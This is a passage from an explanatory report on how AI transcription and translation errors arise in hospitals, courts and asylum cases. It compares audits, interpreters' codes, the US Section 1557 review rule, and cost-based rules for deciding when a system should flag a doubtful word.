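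The right severity grade also depends on what the reader is going to decide, which a human or machine grader cannot know from the sentence alone. Over half of the marked hallucinations came from each model's ten most common phrases, and the most common across the models included "you", "okay", "thank you" and "yes". An extra "okay" is harmless in an earnings call, but after the question "Can I search your car?" it could be the driver's entire consent.

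Hallucinations can appear in transcripts that are otherwise mostly accurate, so readers cannot rely on other errors to warn them. Some hallucinations occurred in clips with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen. The error rates of clips with and without hallucinations overlapped so much that a threshold on word error rate could not separate them.

### Translated discharge instructions

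Most of the recent counts of translation errors concern hospitals' take-home instructions for patients. In an influential 2019 study of emergency department instructions, Khoong and colleagues judged that 2% of Google Translate's Spanish sentences and 8% of its Chinese ones could cause significant harm. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) lists other early results, including 94% accuracy for Spanish and 55% for Armenian. Those two figures may come from *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), which tested both languages with 20 common phrases. A sample of 20 phrases can reveal a gap that wide but is too small to measure rare errors.

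Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, including Khoong, tested newer tools in a follow-up, *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. They used ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate to translate emergency discharge instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the figure was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, according to *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

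The two studies' figures for the risk of harmful errors in Chinese, 8% and 6%, are not directly comparable because the earlier one is per sentence and the later one is per set of instructions. If a set has six sentences and each has an 8% chance of a harmful error, the chance that the set contains at least one is 1 − 0.92⁶, or about 39%. Going from 39% to 6% would be a large improvement. The two studies used different texts and raters, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

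Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, counted errors both ways, and also counted the errors of professional translators. They took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families and divided them into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators scored the sections without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. An error counted as clinically impactful if the scorer expected it to delay or impair care, or to harm the patient.

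| Language | Machine: sections with such an error | Professional: sections | Machine: whole documents | Professional: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The difference between 24% and 12% for Spanish doesn't mean much, because it comes from only eight documents against four. In the other languages the machine did far worse. Perhaps more surprisingly, over half of the professionally translated Chinese documents had at least one error that another translator thought could affect care. Only one person scored each section, so a strict scorer could have raised the rates for a whole language. The comparison between machine and professional translation is more reliable, because the same person always scored both versions.

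Some of these errors would be easier to flag than others. "Make sure the [nasogastric] tube is in the right place" became an instruction about a test tube, and "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". A detector could mark either mistranslated word. But the translation of one asthma plan included "I do not feel good" and omitted the instruction to take rescue medication. An omission leaves no word to highlight, so a system would have to compare the two texts to find it.

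The Seattle hospital chose a dedicated translation model from Microsoft partly because its staff feared that a large language model would hallucinate. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model, the November 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o, on 20 real texts from a children's hospital. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations from 1 to 5. In Bengali the model scored about the same as professional translators (3.6 against 3.5), but in Armenian it scored much lower (2.4 against 3.6). Its Somali translations were also poor, as in Seattle, which suggests that switching to a language model had not solved the problem for languages with little text online.

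When professional linguists corrected ChatGPT's drafts, the results were rated as good as or better than ordinary professional translations in most languages, and the average time per text fell from 16.8 minutes to 7.1. The exception on time was Armenian, where editing took 11.2 minutes and translating from scratch took 13.0, presumably because the drafts needed so much correction. In Somali, editing took only 3.9 minutes, compared with 21 for translating from scratch, but the edited versions scored lower than the professional translations on adequacy, which measures how much of the information survives. Brewster and colleagues don't explain the lower score, but the editors may have accepted too much of the draft.

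Ratings are useful for choosing a tool, but they don't show how many patients would get a dangerous instruction. A text that has one wrong dose but is otherwise well written could still average 4. The same limit applies to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026), though it is closer to live use because it draws on 20 real outpatient consultations. Professional medical interpreters gave ChatGPT a median of 5 out of 6 for accuracy, and gave Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning and translation app, only 2. These medians describe typical exchanges and could miss pivotal errors, which may well occur in unusual ones.

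Wu and colleagues looked for potentially harmful errors in three tools' translations of four sets of emergency instructions. Professional translators found some in the Albanian and Portuguese translations from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot, often where the tool had mistranslated an abbreviation or left it unexplained. They found none in ChatGPT-4's translations, but each tool produced only twelve, four in each of three languages. A tool that made such an error in one document out of five would still produce twelve translations without one about 7% of the time.

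Emerson (2026), in the Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, presented AI translation as good news and argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. No published evaluation appears to support this. St James's Hospital in Dublin, Ireland's largest acute hospital, was still asking suppliers for a translation tool in July 2026 (EchoLive.ie, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*), so any experience with that tool by December would have been a few months old at most.

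The argument is also doubtful. A nurse who gets a strange answer about pain can ask again, point, or examine the patient. An asylum judge may read a translated answer a year later, when the only sign of a mistranslation is that the applicant seems to have changed her story.

### How the audits would treat a lost "not"

One way to compare the audits is to apply each one's method to the same pivotal error, such as "do not take this with alcohol" becoming "do take this with alcohol".

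| Audit | Unit | Treatment of the lost "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Clip of about ten seconds | Ignored, because nothing was added |
| Barański and colleagues | Clip of a few seconds | Ignored, for the same reason |
| Irish Courts Service | Word | One error, equal to a lost "um" |
| Kong and colleagues | Sentence for accuracy, instruction set for harm | An inaccurate sentence, and potential harm if the raters see it as such |
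| Martos and colleagues | Section and document | A clinically impactful error if the scorer expects it to affect care |
| Brewster and colleagues | Text of about 75 words | A lower rating, by however much the rater chooses |

None of these units is a whole medical encounter, in which a patient speaks, a system translates, a doctor replies and someone writes a note. Martos and colleagues come closest to counting pivotal errors, because their scorers had to consider what would happen to the patient. But they counted sections with at least one such error, so a section with one error counts the same as a section with five.

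What a designer of flags would most like to know is how often pivotal words go wrong:

pivotal error rate = pivotal words rendered wrongly ÷ pivotal words in the source

If a hearing has 20,000 words, 200 of them pivotal, and the recogniser gets ten of the pivotal words wrong, those errors add only 0.05 percentage points to the word error rate, but the pivotal error rate is 5%. The Spanish negotiation study reports a separate error rate of this kind for sums of money. None of the audits of medical and court material reports one, partly because someone would first have to go through the source and decide which words the outcome depends on.

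## How interpreters and transcribers signal doubt

Human interpreters have to judge which words matter while people are still talking. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US professional body, addresses this in *Prompts and Examples*, part of a draft revision of its standards of practice. The document prompts interpreters who notice their own error to ask how important it is for the goals of the conversation, and whether now is the time to correct it. This is close to asking whether the word was pivotal. Interpreters' codes also give practical guidance on when to interrupt, whom to tell and what to say.

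### From a missed word to a corrected record

An interpreter who didn't catch a word asks the speaker to repeat it. If the word was clear but unfamiliar, the interpreter asks what it means or, if it is a drug name, asks the doctor to spell it. If a word has no equivalent in the other language, the interpreter asks the speaker to explain it and lets the two sides work out the meaning together.

Suppose a patient says in Spanish that she takes either "sesenta" (sixty) or "setenta" (seventy) milligrams of a drug, and the interpreter can't tell which. NCIHC's guidance leads to roughly this sequence:

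1. The interpreter stops without giving a number.
2. He tells the doctor in English that "the interpreter" did not hear the dose and needs to ask, and tells the patient the same in Spanish.
3. He asks the patient to repeat the dose.
4. He gives the doctor her answer in the first person: "I take seventy milligrams."
5. If it later turns out that she said sixty, he says that the interpreter made a mistake and gives the right figure.

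Interpreters switch to the third person to express their own doubts because they normally speak as the patient, so "I'm not sure about the dose" would sound like the patient's uncertainty. A translation app that reads everything aloud in one voice has the same problem, and would need a different voice or an on-screen label for its uncertainty warnings. Telling both people about the doubt also matters, because otherwise the doctor hears only an unexplained exchange in Spanish.

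NCIHC also wants interpreters to ask about some phrases they heard clearly. In one of its scenarios, a doctor tells a dying patient's family "comfort measures only". The interpreter asks whether this means stopping curative treatment, starting hospice care or only managing pain. A confidence score would probably not prompt that question, because the three words are easy to translate literally.

The National Center for State Courts' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2016) requires court interpreters to get the judge's permission before explaining a term that has no direct equivalent or a misunderstanding that only they can clear up. They must also correct any error they discover during the proceedings. The code on Fairfax County's website uses nearly the same words. Under Washington State's *Rule 11.2. Code of Conduct for Court Interpreters*, interpreters must correct substantive errors "as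 soon as possible" and should accept challenges to their work professionally.

Sometimes an interpreter has doubts about the whole assignment. Under the South Dakota Unified Judicial System's *Interpreter Code of Ethics*, interpreters with any reservation about their ability to complete an assignment must tell the judge immediately. NCIHC's version covers a patient who speaks an unfamiliar regional variety. The interpreter looks for a better-qualified colleague and, if there is none, warns everyone to expect more questions than usual. A translation system that is weak in Somali could give a similar warning at the start of a conversation, before anyone relies on its translations.

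California Courts' *CIP Ethics Manual* (2024) has separate entries for ambiguities and double negatives. Both can be pivotal, and an interpreter can do harm by making them clearer. If a lawyer asks "You didn't sign it, did you?" and the witness answers "Yes", he could mean that he signed or that the lawyer is right, so an interpreter who guesses is answering for him.

Lawyers may want their questions to be ambiguous. Good (2025), in *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures*, cites the interpreting scholar Cecilia Wadensjö, who observed that courts would struggle if interpreters could clarify an attorney's deliberately ambiguous question. So automatically asking the lawyer for clarification ("Did you mean the car or the house?") might change the cross-examination. It is better to keep the ambiguity where the other language allows it, and to tell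 the judge where the translation has to settle on one meaning.

The British asylum system gives interpreters less freedom. Good, who has written expert reports for Tamil appeals, quotes the code of UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that handles asylum claims. The code requires interpreters to stay as close to verbatim as English allows, and they may not ask applicants what an answer means without the interviewing officer's permission. Rycroft, an experienced legal interpreter whom Good cites, says that interpreters at the main interview may ask for repetition, seek permission to clarify, or step in over a misunderstanding. Otherwise they must stay silent, even if they suspect that one side has missed the other's meaning.

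The asylum tribunal's handbook is slightly less strict. Interpreters must use the witness's exact words but may alert the judge to an unstated cultural assumption. Good calls this guidance potentially contradictory. It is also hard to follow, because an interpreter who cannot find an exact equivalent for a word has already departed from a verbatim translation and must decide whether the difference matters.

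### Marks on the page

A forensic transcriber works from a recording and usually has nobody to ask, so they mark any doubt in the transcript itself. Notation varies between offices, but the forms below are common. The examples are invented.

| Problem | Entry in the transcript | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too faint to hear | "I gave it to [inaudible, 00:14:06]" | Listen again at that point |
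| Audible but not understandable | "He said [unintelligible] before he left" | Ask another listener, or someone who knows the dialect |
| Two possible readings | "I [did / didn't] sign it" | Treat neither reading as established |
| A name spelled by ear | "I met Mr Hadley [phonetic]" | Check the spelling elsewhere |
| A term with a wider meaning | "my brother [note: the original word also covers some cousins]" | Ask which relative the speaker meant |

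These entries give the reader much more information than a low score on a word would. "[did / didn't]" shows both what is in doubt and that the answer could reverse the meaning. Marking a gap is also safer than guessing. A transcriber following these conventions would have marked every stretch of the Bradford and Leicester recordings that the phoneticians could not make out. The recogniser mostly wrote ordinary words in those places.

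When the recording is in another language, the transcriber prints the original beside the translation, as in the "roncando" interrogation. This layout lets a second translator dispute a word without starting again. It also separates doubt about what the person said, marked in the Spanish column, from doubt about what it means, noted in the English column. Chains of AI models usually lose this distinction when one model passes its text to the next.

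Washington's rule discourages interpreters from translating recordings, such as emergency calls, aloud in court, and recommends preparing a transcript and written translation beforehand. If the judge orders a live translation anyway, the interpreter should comply but state on the record that they cannot guarantee its accuracy. This general warning protects the interpreter and alerts the judge to possible errors, but it doesn't show which words were hard to make out, as the marks in a proper transcript would.

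### Reading the record back

Read-back gives the speaker a chance to find errors that nobody marked. The interpreter translates the written record aloud into the speaker's language, and the speaker corrects it before signing. For many years, British tribunals expected this for asylum applicants' witness statements. A 2022 rule change left lawyers unsure whether statements had to be drafted in the applicant's language. Since November 2024, a statement drafted in English for someone who doesn't understand English must again include confirmation, signed by both the witness and the interpreter, that the interpreter read it back.

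Asylum interviews have weaker safeguards against error. According to Good, interpreters no longer routinely have to read the interview transcript back to the applicant. If the applicant's solicitor attends with a second interpreter, neither may comment until the end, even when the interpreting is going badly. The Home Office's AI summaries are therefore based on transcripts that applicants may never have heard in their own language.

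Read-back would probably have caught the Afghan woman's "we", because the Pashto words for "I" and "we" differ and she knew she had been alone. It works less well when one word in the other language covers two English words. In everyday Tamil, for example, "kal" means both foot and leg. If an applicant says soldiers stabbed his "kal", an interpreter may reasonably write "leg". At read-back, "leg" becomes "kal" again, and the applicant agrees. A medical report that places the scar on his foot then appears to contradict him. Automatic backtranslation can fail in the same way.

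An interpreter who misunderstood a word the first time may repeat the mistake when reading the statement back, so a different interpreter makes a better check. Reading back a long interview also takes time, and a tired applicant may stop listening closely. The signature can then become a problem if the applicant later corrects the statement, because they have already confirmed that it was accurate.

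NCIHC describes a quicker version for people who speak some of the other person's language. If a doctor says a sentence in Spanish that doesn't seem to be what they meant, the interpreter translates it back into English so that the doctor can confirm the meaning or correct it right away.

### How often interpreters get it wrong

The codes describe good practice, but the best-known counts of actual errors come from American clinics. In 2003 Glenn Flores and colleagues published an analysis of 13 recorded paediatric visits in Spanish and English. They found 396 interpreting errors, about 31 per visit, and just over half were omissions. They judged that 63% of the errors could have had clinical consequences. For example, one interpreter told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears. The share of errors with possible consequences was 53% for the hospital's professional interpreters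 and 77% for stand-ins, who included nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling.

Flores and colleagues followed this in 2012 with a study of 57 visits to children's emergency departments. They found a similar number of errors per visit, about 33, but judged only 18% of them potentially consequential. That share was 12% for professional interpreters, 22% for untrained stand-ins and 20% where there was no interpreter. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, it was 2%.

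It's hard to say how much of the drop from 63% to 18% reflects better interpreting, because the settings and the researchers' judgements also differed. The comparisons within each study are more trustworthy, and in both, a smaller share of the professionals' errors were dangerous. In 2015 Anna Nápoles and colleagues also found that professionals were considerably more accurate than stand-ins at Spanish-speaking patients' appointments. Professionals who worked by video did about as well as those in the room.

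Even professional interpreters make dozens of small errors in a visit, so a machine doesn't need to be perfect to compete with them. But the interpreter studies counted errors in speech, while the hospital audits of machine translation mostly counted faulty sentences or documents, so comparing their percentages doesn't show whether a tool is better than an interpreter. Error counts also don't show how often an interpreter was unsure and asked. A machine could match the 12% and still be less reliable if the professional's questions prevented the gravest mistakes.

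### An interpreter's choice becomes the applicant's inconsistency

Good gives no error rate for asylum interpreting, and many of his examples contain no clear error. In one British appeal, a Tamil man said he had arrived in Colombo on 21 September 1999. The Home Office's representative pointed out that his interview record gave August. The man agreed it was August, then said September, and finally suggested he must have forgotten.

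The Tamil month of Avani runs from mid-August to mid-September. Good thinks that one interpreter probably translated it as "August" and another as "September", which would make the applicant look inconsistent even though he had said the same thing both times. Nobody at the hearing explained this to the judge, although the applicant's own solicitor spoke Tamil. Good cannot prove what the applicant said at the first interview, but his explanation is plausible, and a month that overlaps two English ones can cause this confusion whether or not it did here.

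Another applicant said at his hearing that two of his brothers had joined the Tamil Tigers, an armed separatist group. The Home Office's representative objected that the applicant had named only one in his earlier interview. Tamil has separate words for an elder brother ("annan") and a younger one ("tampi"), but no general word for "brother", and both words also cover some cousins. The interpreter at the hearing asked about both elder and younger brothers. If the interpreter at the earlier interview asked about only one kind, the applicant could have given a truthful but incomplete answer.

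Each new interpreter adds another chance of this. According to Good, five or more may contribute to a single asylum claim, at interviews, in a solicitor's office, at medical examinations and in court. Court interpreters don't see the case documents, so they can't check how a colleague translated a word. People rarely challenge the interpreting, since there is seldom anyone else present who knows both languages, and complaints after the hearing usually fail.

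A confidence score might miss this, because "August" is a reasonable translation of "Avani". A more useful flag would be a note that keeps the original word, such as "August [Avani, mid-August to mid-September]". With that note in the interview record, a representative who later sees "September" can consider that both months may refer to Avani before alleging a contradiction.

Mohammad Shehadeh, a Manchester school student, spoke to two immigration practitioners, an interpreter and a professional body for a Refugee Law Initiative blog post. One practitioner described an applicant who seemed coherent in one hearing and inconsistent in another, though only the interpreter had changed. The interpreter he spoke to admitted omitting and editing material under time pressure. Four conversations can't show how common these problems are, but the accounts fit what Good observed in court.

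### Why interpreters hesitate to interrupt

Interpreters have reasons not to mention a doubt. Good found that interpreters vary greatly in how often they intervene, partly because frequent interventions make them look incompetent. An Arabic interpreter from Egypt may not want to admit having trouble understanding a Moroccan. One interpreter told Good that she improved applicants' grammar so that nobody would blame her for the mistakes. She then worried that applicants would sound less articulate, and so less credible, when a different interpreter worked at their next hearing.

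Interruptions can also damage testimony. People telling a long story lose their place when they have to stop after every sentence, and may say less than they intended. Rycroft found that some applicants didn't realise part of an interrupted answer was missing from the transcript. Under the Indiana Courts' rules, an interpreter's presence should be "as unobtrusive as possible", which is difficult if the interpreter asks frequent questions.

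An active interpreter may also start to influence the case. Good watched a Farsi interpreter who prevented confusion over dates and the status of the Iranian gendarmerie, but who also "corrected" the lawyer's questions and once upset the normal order of the hearing. In a harder example from Rycroft, Romanian applicants often failed to explain that moving within Romania would have required a residence visa from the police they were fleeing. An interpreter who knew this might help them by saying so, but a judge could reasonably object that the interpreter was giving evidence.

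The profession replies that interpreting includes clarifying a word but not supplying an argument. Good cites a survey of court interpreters in New Zealand, all of whom wanted to keep strictly to interpreting. NCIHC asks interpreters to put questions back to the participants instead of answering for them, and to choose a good moment for corrections. By this standard, an interpreter may say "The interpreter did not hear the date" but not "He couldn't move because he needed a visa," unless the applicant has said so.

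This reply is convincing for words that the interpreter did not hear or understand, because an interruption of a few seconds can prevent an error that would be almost impossible to correct a year later. It is less convincing for the many words that have only an approximate equivalent, because stopping for each one would break up the testimony. Many of those could be noted in the transcript without interrupting the speaker. A machine could add such notes silently, though the company selling it might worry that they would make it look incompetent.

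Even a well-chosen question can hurt the speaker. When one young Tamil could not say whether the man he called his uncle was a maternal or paternal uncle, the Home Office concluded that he had no such uncle and rejected his claim partly for that reason. Good treats the case as one in which neither side understood the other's culture. A system that asked "Your mother's brother or your father's?" would need to allow "the speaker did not choose" as a recorded answer, without presenting it as evasion.

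### The American rule on machine translation

Interpreters decide when to speak up partly by how unsure they are. The main American rule on machine translation in health care instead looks at how much depends on the text. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding, including discrimination against people with limited English. The regulation behind it appears in eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these applies:

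- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions with drug doses would clearly qualify. Nguyen (2026), in the law firm guide *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, observes that many health-care documents will meet at least one condition. Because review doesn't depend on the machine's confidence, it can also catch errors that the model rated as highly probable. But the translator has to read everything. The rule doesn't require the software to flag doubtful words, and a tired reviewer may miss the one wrong dose in a fluent text.

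When the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the rule, it argued that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for use in health care, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Error rates are no longer that high for the best tools in Spanish, but they still are in the Somali and Armenian results from children's hospitals. Exempting individual languages once tools become good enough for them might therefore be reasonable, but a general exemption would not be.

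The rule is less clear about live conversation. eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions* describes machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output, which could cover a phone app that listens, translates and speaks. For spoken communication, however, a provider must offer a qualified interpreter, who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages and follows accepted ethical principles. Nguyen concludes that the framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI interpreting. The review requirement doesn't apply to an AI scribe that turns an English consultation into an English note, because the scribe doesn't translate, even though it can record the wrong dose just as easily.

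In an emergency, human review of a machine translation can wait until after the translation is used. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to providers from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives the example of an ambulance worker who uses machine translation while someone finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. This check can reveal that a patient misunderstood a question about allergies, but only if the app has saved both sides of the conversation. It may also come after the patient has received the drug.

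For less important documents that need no review, the letter says providers should warn patients that the translation may contain errors. This is official guidance but, unlike the regulation, it is not binding. Nguyen points out that only months earlier the same office had decided against requiring providers to notify patients about machine translation. MasterWord, a language-services company, recommends industry labels in its *Section 1557 Checklist 2025* (2025) that distinguish a "bilingually reviewed translation" from an "unedited machine translation". A nurse can learn from such a label whether anyone has checked the document, but not that "fifteen" on the second page is the doubtful word.

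The review requirement remained in force in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the wider regulation that extended protection to gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) confirmed that the other provisions still applied, and HHS said it would continue to enforce protections based on national origin.

In July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under another civil-rights law, Title VI. This could make it harder to challenge poor language services under that law. But the change applies only to Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains, and it does not alter the text of the machine-translation rule.

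A California bill would have gone further by excluding AI without human review from the state's definitions of a qualified interpreter and translator. A legislative committee held it back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025).

### What a machine would have to copy

To signal doubt as a careful interpreter or transcriber does, a system would have to:

- stop before a word it cannot settle, and leave a marked gap or both readings if nobody can answer;
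- keep its own questions clearly separate from the speaker's words, and put them to both people in their own languages;
- ask for repetition, spelling or an explanation, depending on what caused the doubt;
- keep the original term beside an approximate translation;
- correct an earlier error openly, including in any note or summary that already contains it;
- say at the outset when it handles the language or dialect too poorly for the task.

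Some of an interpreter's other checks depend on being able to hear or see the people talking. A system that receives only a transcript cannot:

- hear the hesitation or irony that changes what "yes" means;
- tell that two people spoke at once, or that an answer came from a relative instead of the patient;
- see an applicant point to his foot as he says "kal";
- notice a patient's puzzled face and ask whether she understood.

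## When a flag is worth its cost

Interpreters have to weigh each question against the interruption it causes. Engineers who built machines to read printed characters faced a similar choice. A machine could guess at a smudged character or reject it and leave it for a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for choosing between the two.

Chow's rule compares the cost of an error with the cost of a rejection. The machine should reject a character when the chance that its best reading is wrong exceeds

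t = (cost of rejecting − cost of reading correctly) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of reading correctly)

A correct reading usually costs nothing, so if a human check costs 5 cents and a wrong character costs a dollar, a flag is worth its cost when the chance of error exceeds t = 5%. The exact probability matters only near this threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that costs a fifth as much as an error. The machine should then answer whenever its confidence is above 80%, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

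### Coverage and the errors that remain

Researchers now call this approach selective prediction: a model answers where its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to a person. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system by two numbers:

coverage = cases the system answers ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases the system answers

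Suppose a recogniser writes 1,000 words, flags 50 of them and gets 4 of the other 950 wrong. Its coverage is 95% and its selective risk is about 0.4%. Flagging more words lowers the coverage and, if words with lower confidence scores are more often wrong, lowers the risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off for image classifiers. One classifier sorted small photographs into ten categories and mislabelled about 6.5% of them when it had to label every picture. The researchers used one set of labelled pictures to find a confidence threshold for each of several target error rates, then tested the thresholds on another set.

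| Target error rate | Pictures labelled (coverage) | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

The first rejections prevent the most errors. The system would have been wrong on nearly half of the first 4% of pictures it rejected, but on only about one in eleven of the additional pictures it rejected between the last two rows. Chow had proved that the curve flattens like this under the optimal rule, so each further cut in errors requires more rejections than the one before.

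Demanding that unflagged text contain no errors is unrealistic. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that a guarantee of zero errors can force a system to reject every input, even with clean data and a simple type of classifier.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A developer can set a maximum error rate and have the model answer as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases to answer and minimize errors among them. Setting the share would suit a court whose only interpreter has time to check twenty words per hearing. But in their usual form, both methods weight all errors equally, as word error rate does.

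### A cost rule for single words

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting can differ from case to case. For words in a transcript, the loss from an error has to vary as well, and the rule must allow for questions that fail to repair the error. That makes four quantities:

- p, the chance that the word is wrong;
- L, the loss if it is wrong and stays in the text;
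- r, the chance that asking repairs the error;
- c, the cost of asking.

Without a flag, the expected loss is p × L. With a flag, it is c plus the loss from errors that survive the question, which is p × (1 − r) × L. The flag is the cheaper choice when

p × L × r > c

or, put as a threshold on doubt, when p > c ÷ (L × r).

The system may need to flag one word and not another even when it is equally confident in both. Suppose a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a question (L = 100c), and asking repairs 80% of such errors (r = 0.8). The threshold for the chance of error is then 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25%, so the system should ask even when the dose has a 98.5% chance of being right. For a filler word with L = 0.5c and the same r, the threshold is 250%, so the system should never flag the word, even if it is almost certainly wrong.

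The values in this table are invented.

| Word and question | p | L | r | p × L × r | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Um": "Could you repeat that?" | 40% | 0.5c | 0.8 | 0.16c | No |
| "Tuesday" in small talk: "Which day?" | 10% | 3c | 0.8 | 0.24c | No |
| "Tuesday" in an alibi: "Which day?" | 10% | 100c | 0.8 | 8c | Yes |
| "Uncle": "Could you repeat that?" | 50% | 20c | 0.02 | 0.2c | No |
| "Uncle": "Your mother's brother or your father's?" | 50% | 20c | 0.9 | 9c | Yes |

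The two "uncle" rows differ only in r, so a system that can ask only for repetition should leave the word alone.

The system can use the same arithmetic to choose between kinds of flag. Suppose a silent note in the transcript costs a tenth as much as a question but leads to a correction only 30% of the time. For the dose, the system should do nothing when p is below about 0.3%, add a note when p is between 0.3% and 1.8%, and ask a question when p is higher.

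Questions can also do harm, as the one about the young Tamil's uncle did. If asking about a correct dose leads to a wrong one 1% of the time, the threshold for asking rises from 1.25% to about 2.5%. The cost c also includes the damage that interruptions do to testimony, so it may rise with each question.

### Where the stakes come from

A system can estimate p from its own scores, but those scores don't measure L. The simplest way to estimate L is to use a list of word types, such as negations, numbers, drug names and pronouns. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026) used a similar division in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, which tested a model that turns operators' requests into commands for network switches. They sorted the words of each command into fixed keywords and values that the operator supplies. Two of their example commands differ by only one character, but one lets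 ten devices use a port and the other lets one. A common measure of text similarity scores the pair at 0.933 out of 1.

The list also helped show what to ask. Doubt about a value tended to mean the operator had left something out, while doubt about a keyword tended to mean the request was unclear. A translation app could likewise ask the user to supply a missing number or rephrase a sentence. But a list treats all words of one type alike and misses pivotal words that look ordinary. It would probably omit "search", the verb that decided the Kansas case.

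The questions the decision-maker has to answer are a better guide. A pharmacist needs to know the drug and the dose, and a trooper needs to know whether the driver consented. For each doubtful word, a program could substitute the next most likely reading and check whether any of those answers changes. Replacing "fifteen" with "fifty" changes the dose, but removing "um" doesn't change any of the answers. This works less well in asylum cases, because a detail may not become pivotal until someone compares it with a later statement. Any detail the applicant may have to repeat, such as a date, a relative or who was present, therefore needs a fairly high L from the start.

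A language model could also estimate the stakes of each word from the whole conversation. It might rate "search" as important, but someone would need to check its estimates against human judgements.

Letting the model decide when to flag is also risky. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested language models on questions with increasing penalties for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, since the questions had not become harder. But the models also did not decline to answer more often, and their average scores on the hardest sets of questions fell well below zero.

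*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is more encouraging because it found that confidence affects whether a model answers. Without an instructed threshold, Google's Gemma 27B was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of 38.6%, which would be far too low for a dose. When the researchers stated a threshold, a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

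Developers can try to train a model to follow this rule by using a score that matches it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a threshold of 0.85 means that a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and abstaining scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 85%. However, training with this score doesn't guarantee that the model estimates that chance correctly. For now, it is safer to have the model supply p, take L from an agreed table or a checked estimate, and let ordinary code apply the rule.

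Someone still has to choose values for L and c. Geifman and El-Yaniv observe that meaningful costs are often hard to state, and give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. For flags, only the ratio of L to c matters. If the threshold is 1.25%, flags that just meet it turn up one wrong dose in every 80 questions on average. Doctors can say whether 80 short questions are too many to find one wrong dose, even if they may not be able to put a number on its harm.

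Often one person bears c and another bears L. A question takes a minute of a caseworker's time, but the applicant may lose the whole claim if an error goes unflagged. The company selling the system may also prefer fewer interruptions. So neither the vendor nor the agency should set the ratio alone. A court or hospital could set it with interpreters and representatives of applicants or patients, and publish it. They could also assign different losses to different errors on the same word. Chow's formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in a police interview, turning "I didn't" into "I did" may be much worse than the reverse.

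### What the confidence scores have to get right

The cost rule works only if p is about right. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, because the estimates are inexact. All current speech and translation models estimate their confidence this way, so someone has to test whether their scores are calibrated.

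The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort words into bins by confidence and, in each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of words that are right:

expected calibration error = Σ over bins of (words in bin ÷ all words) × |share right − average confidence|

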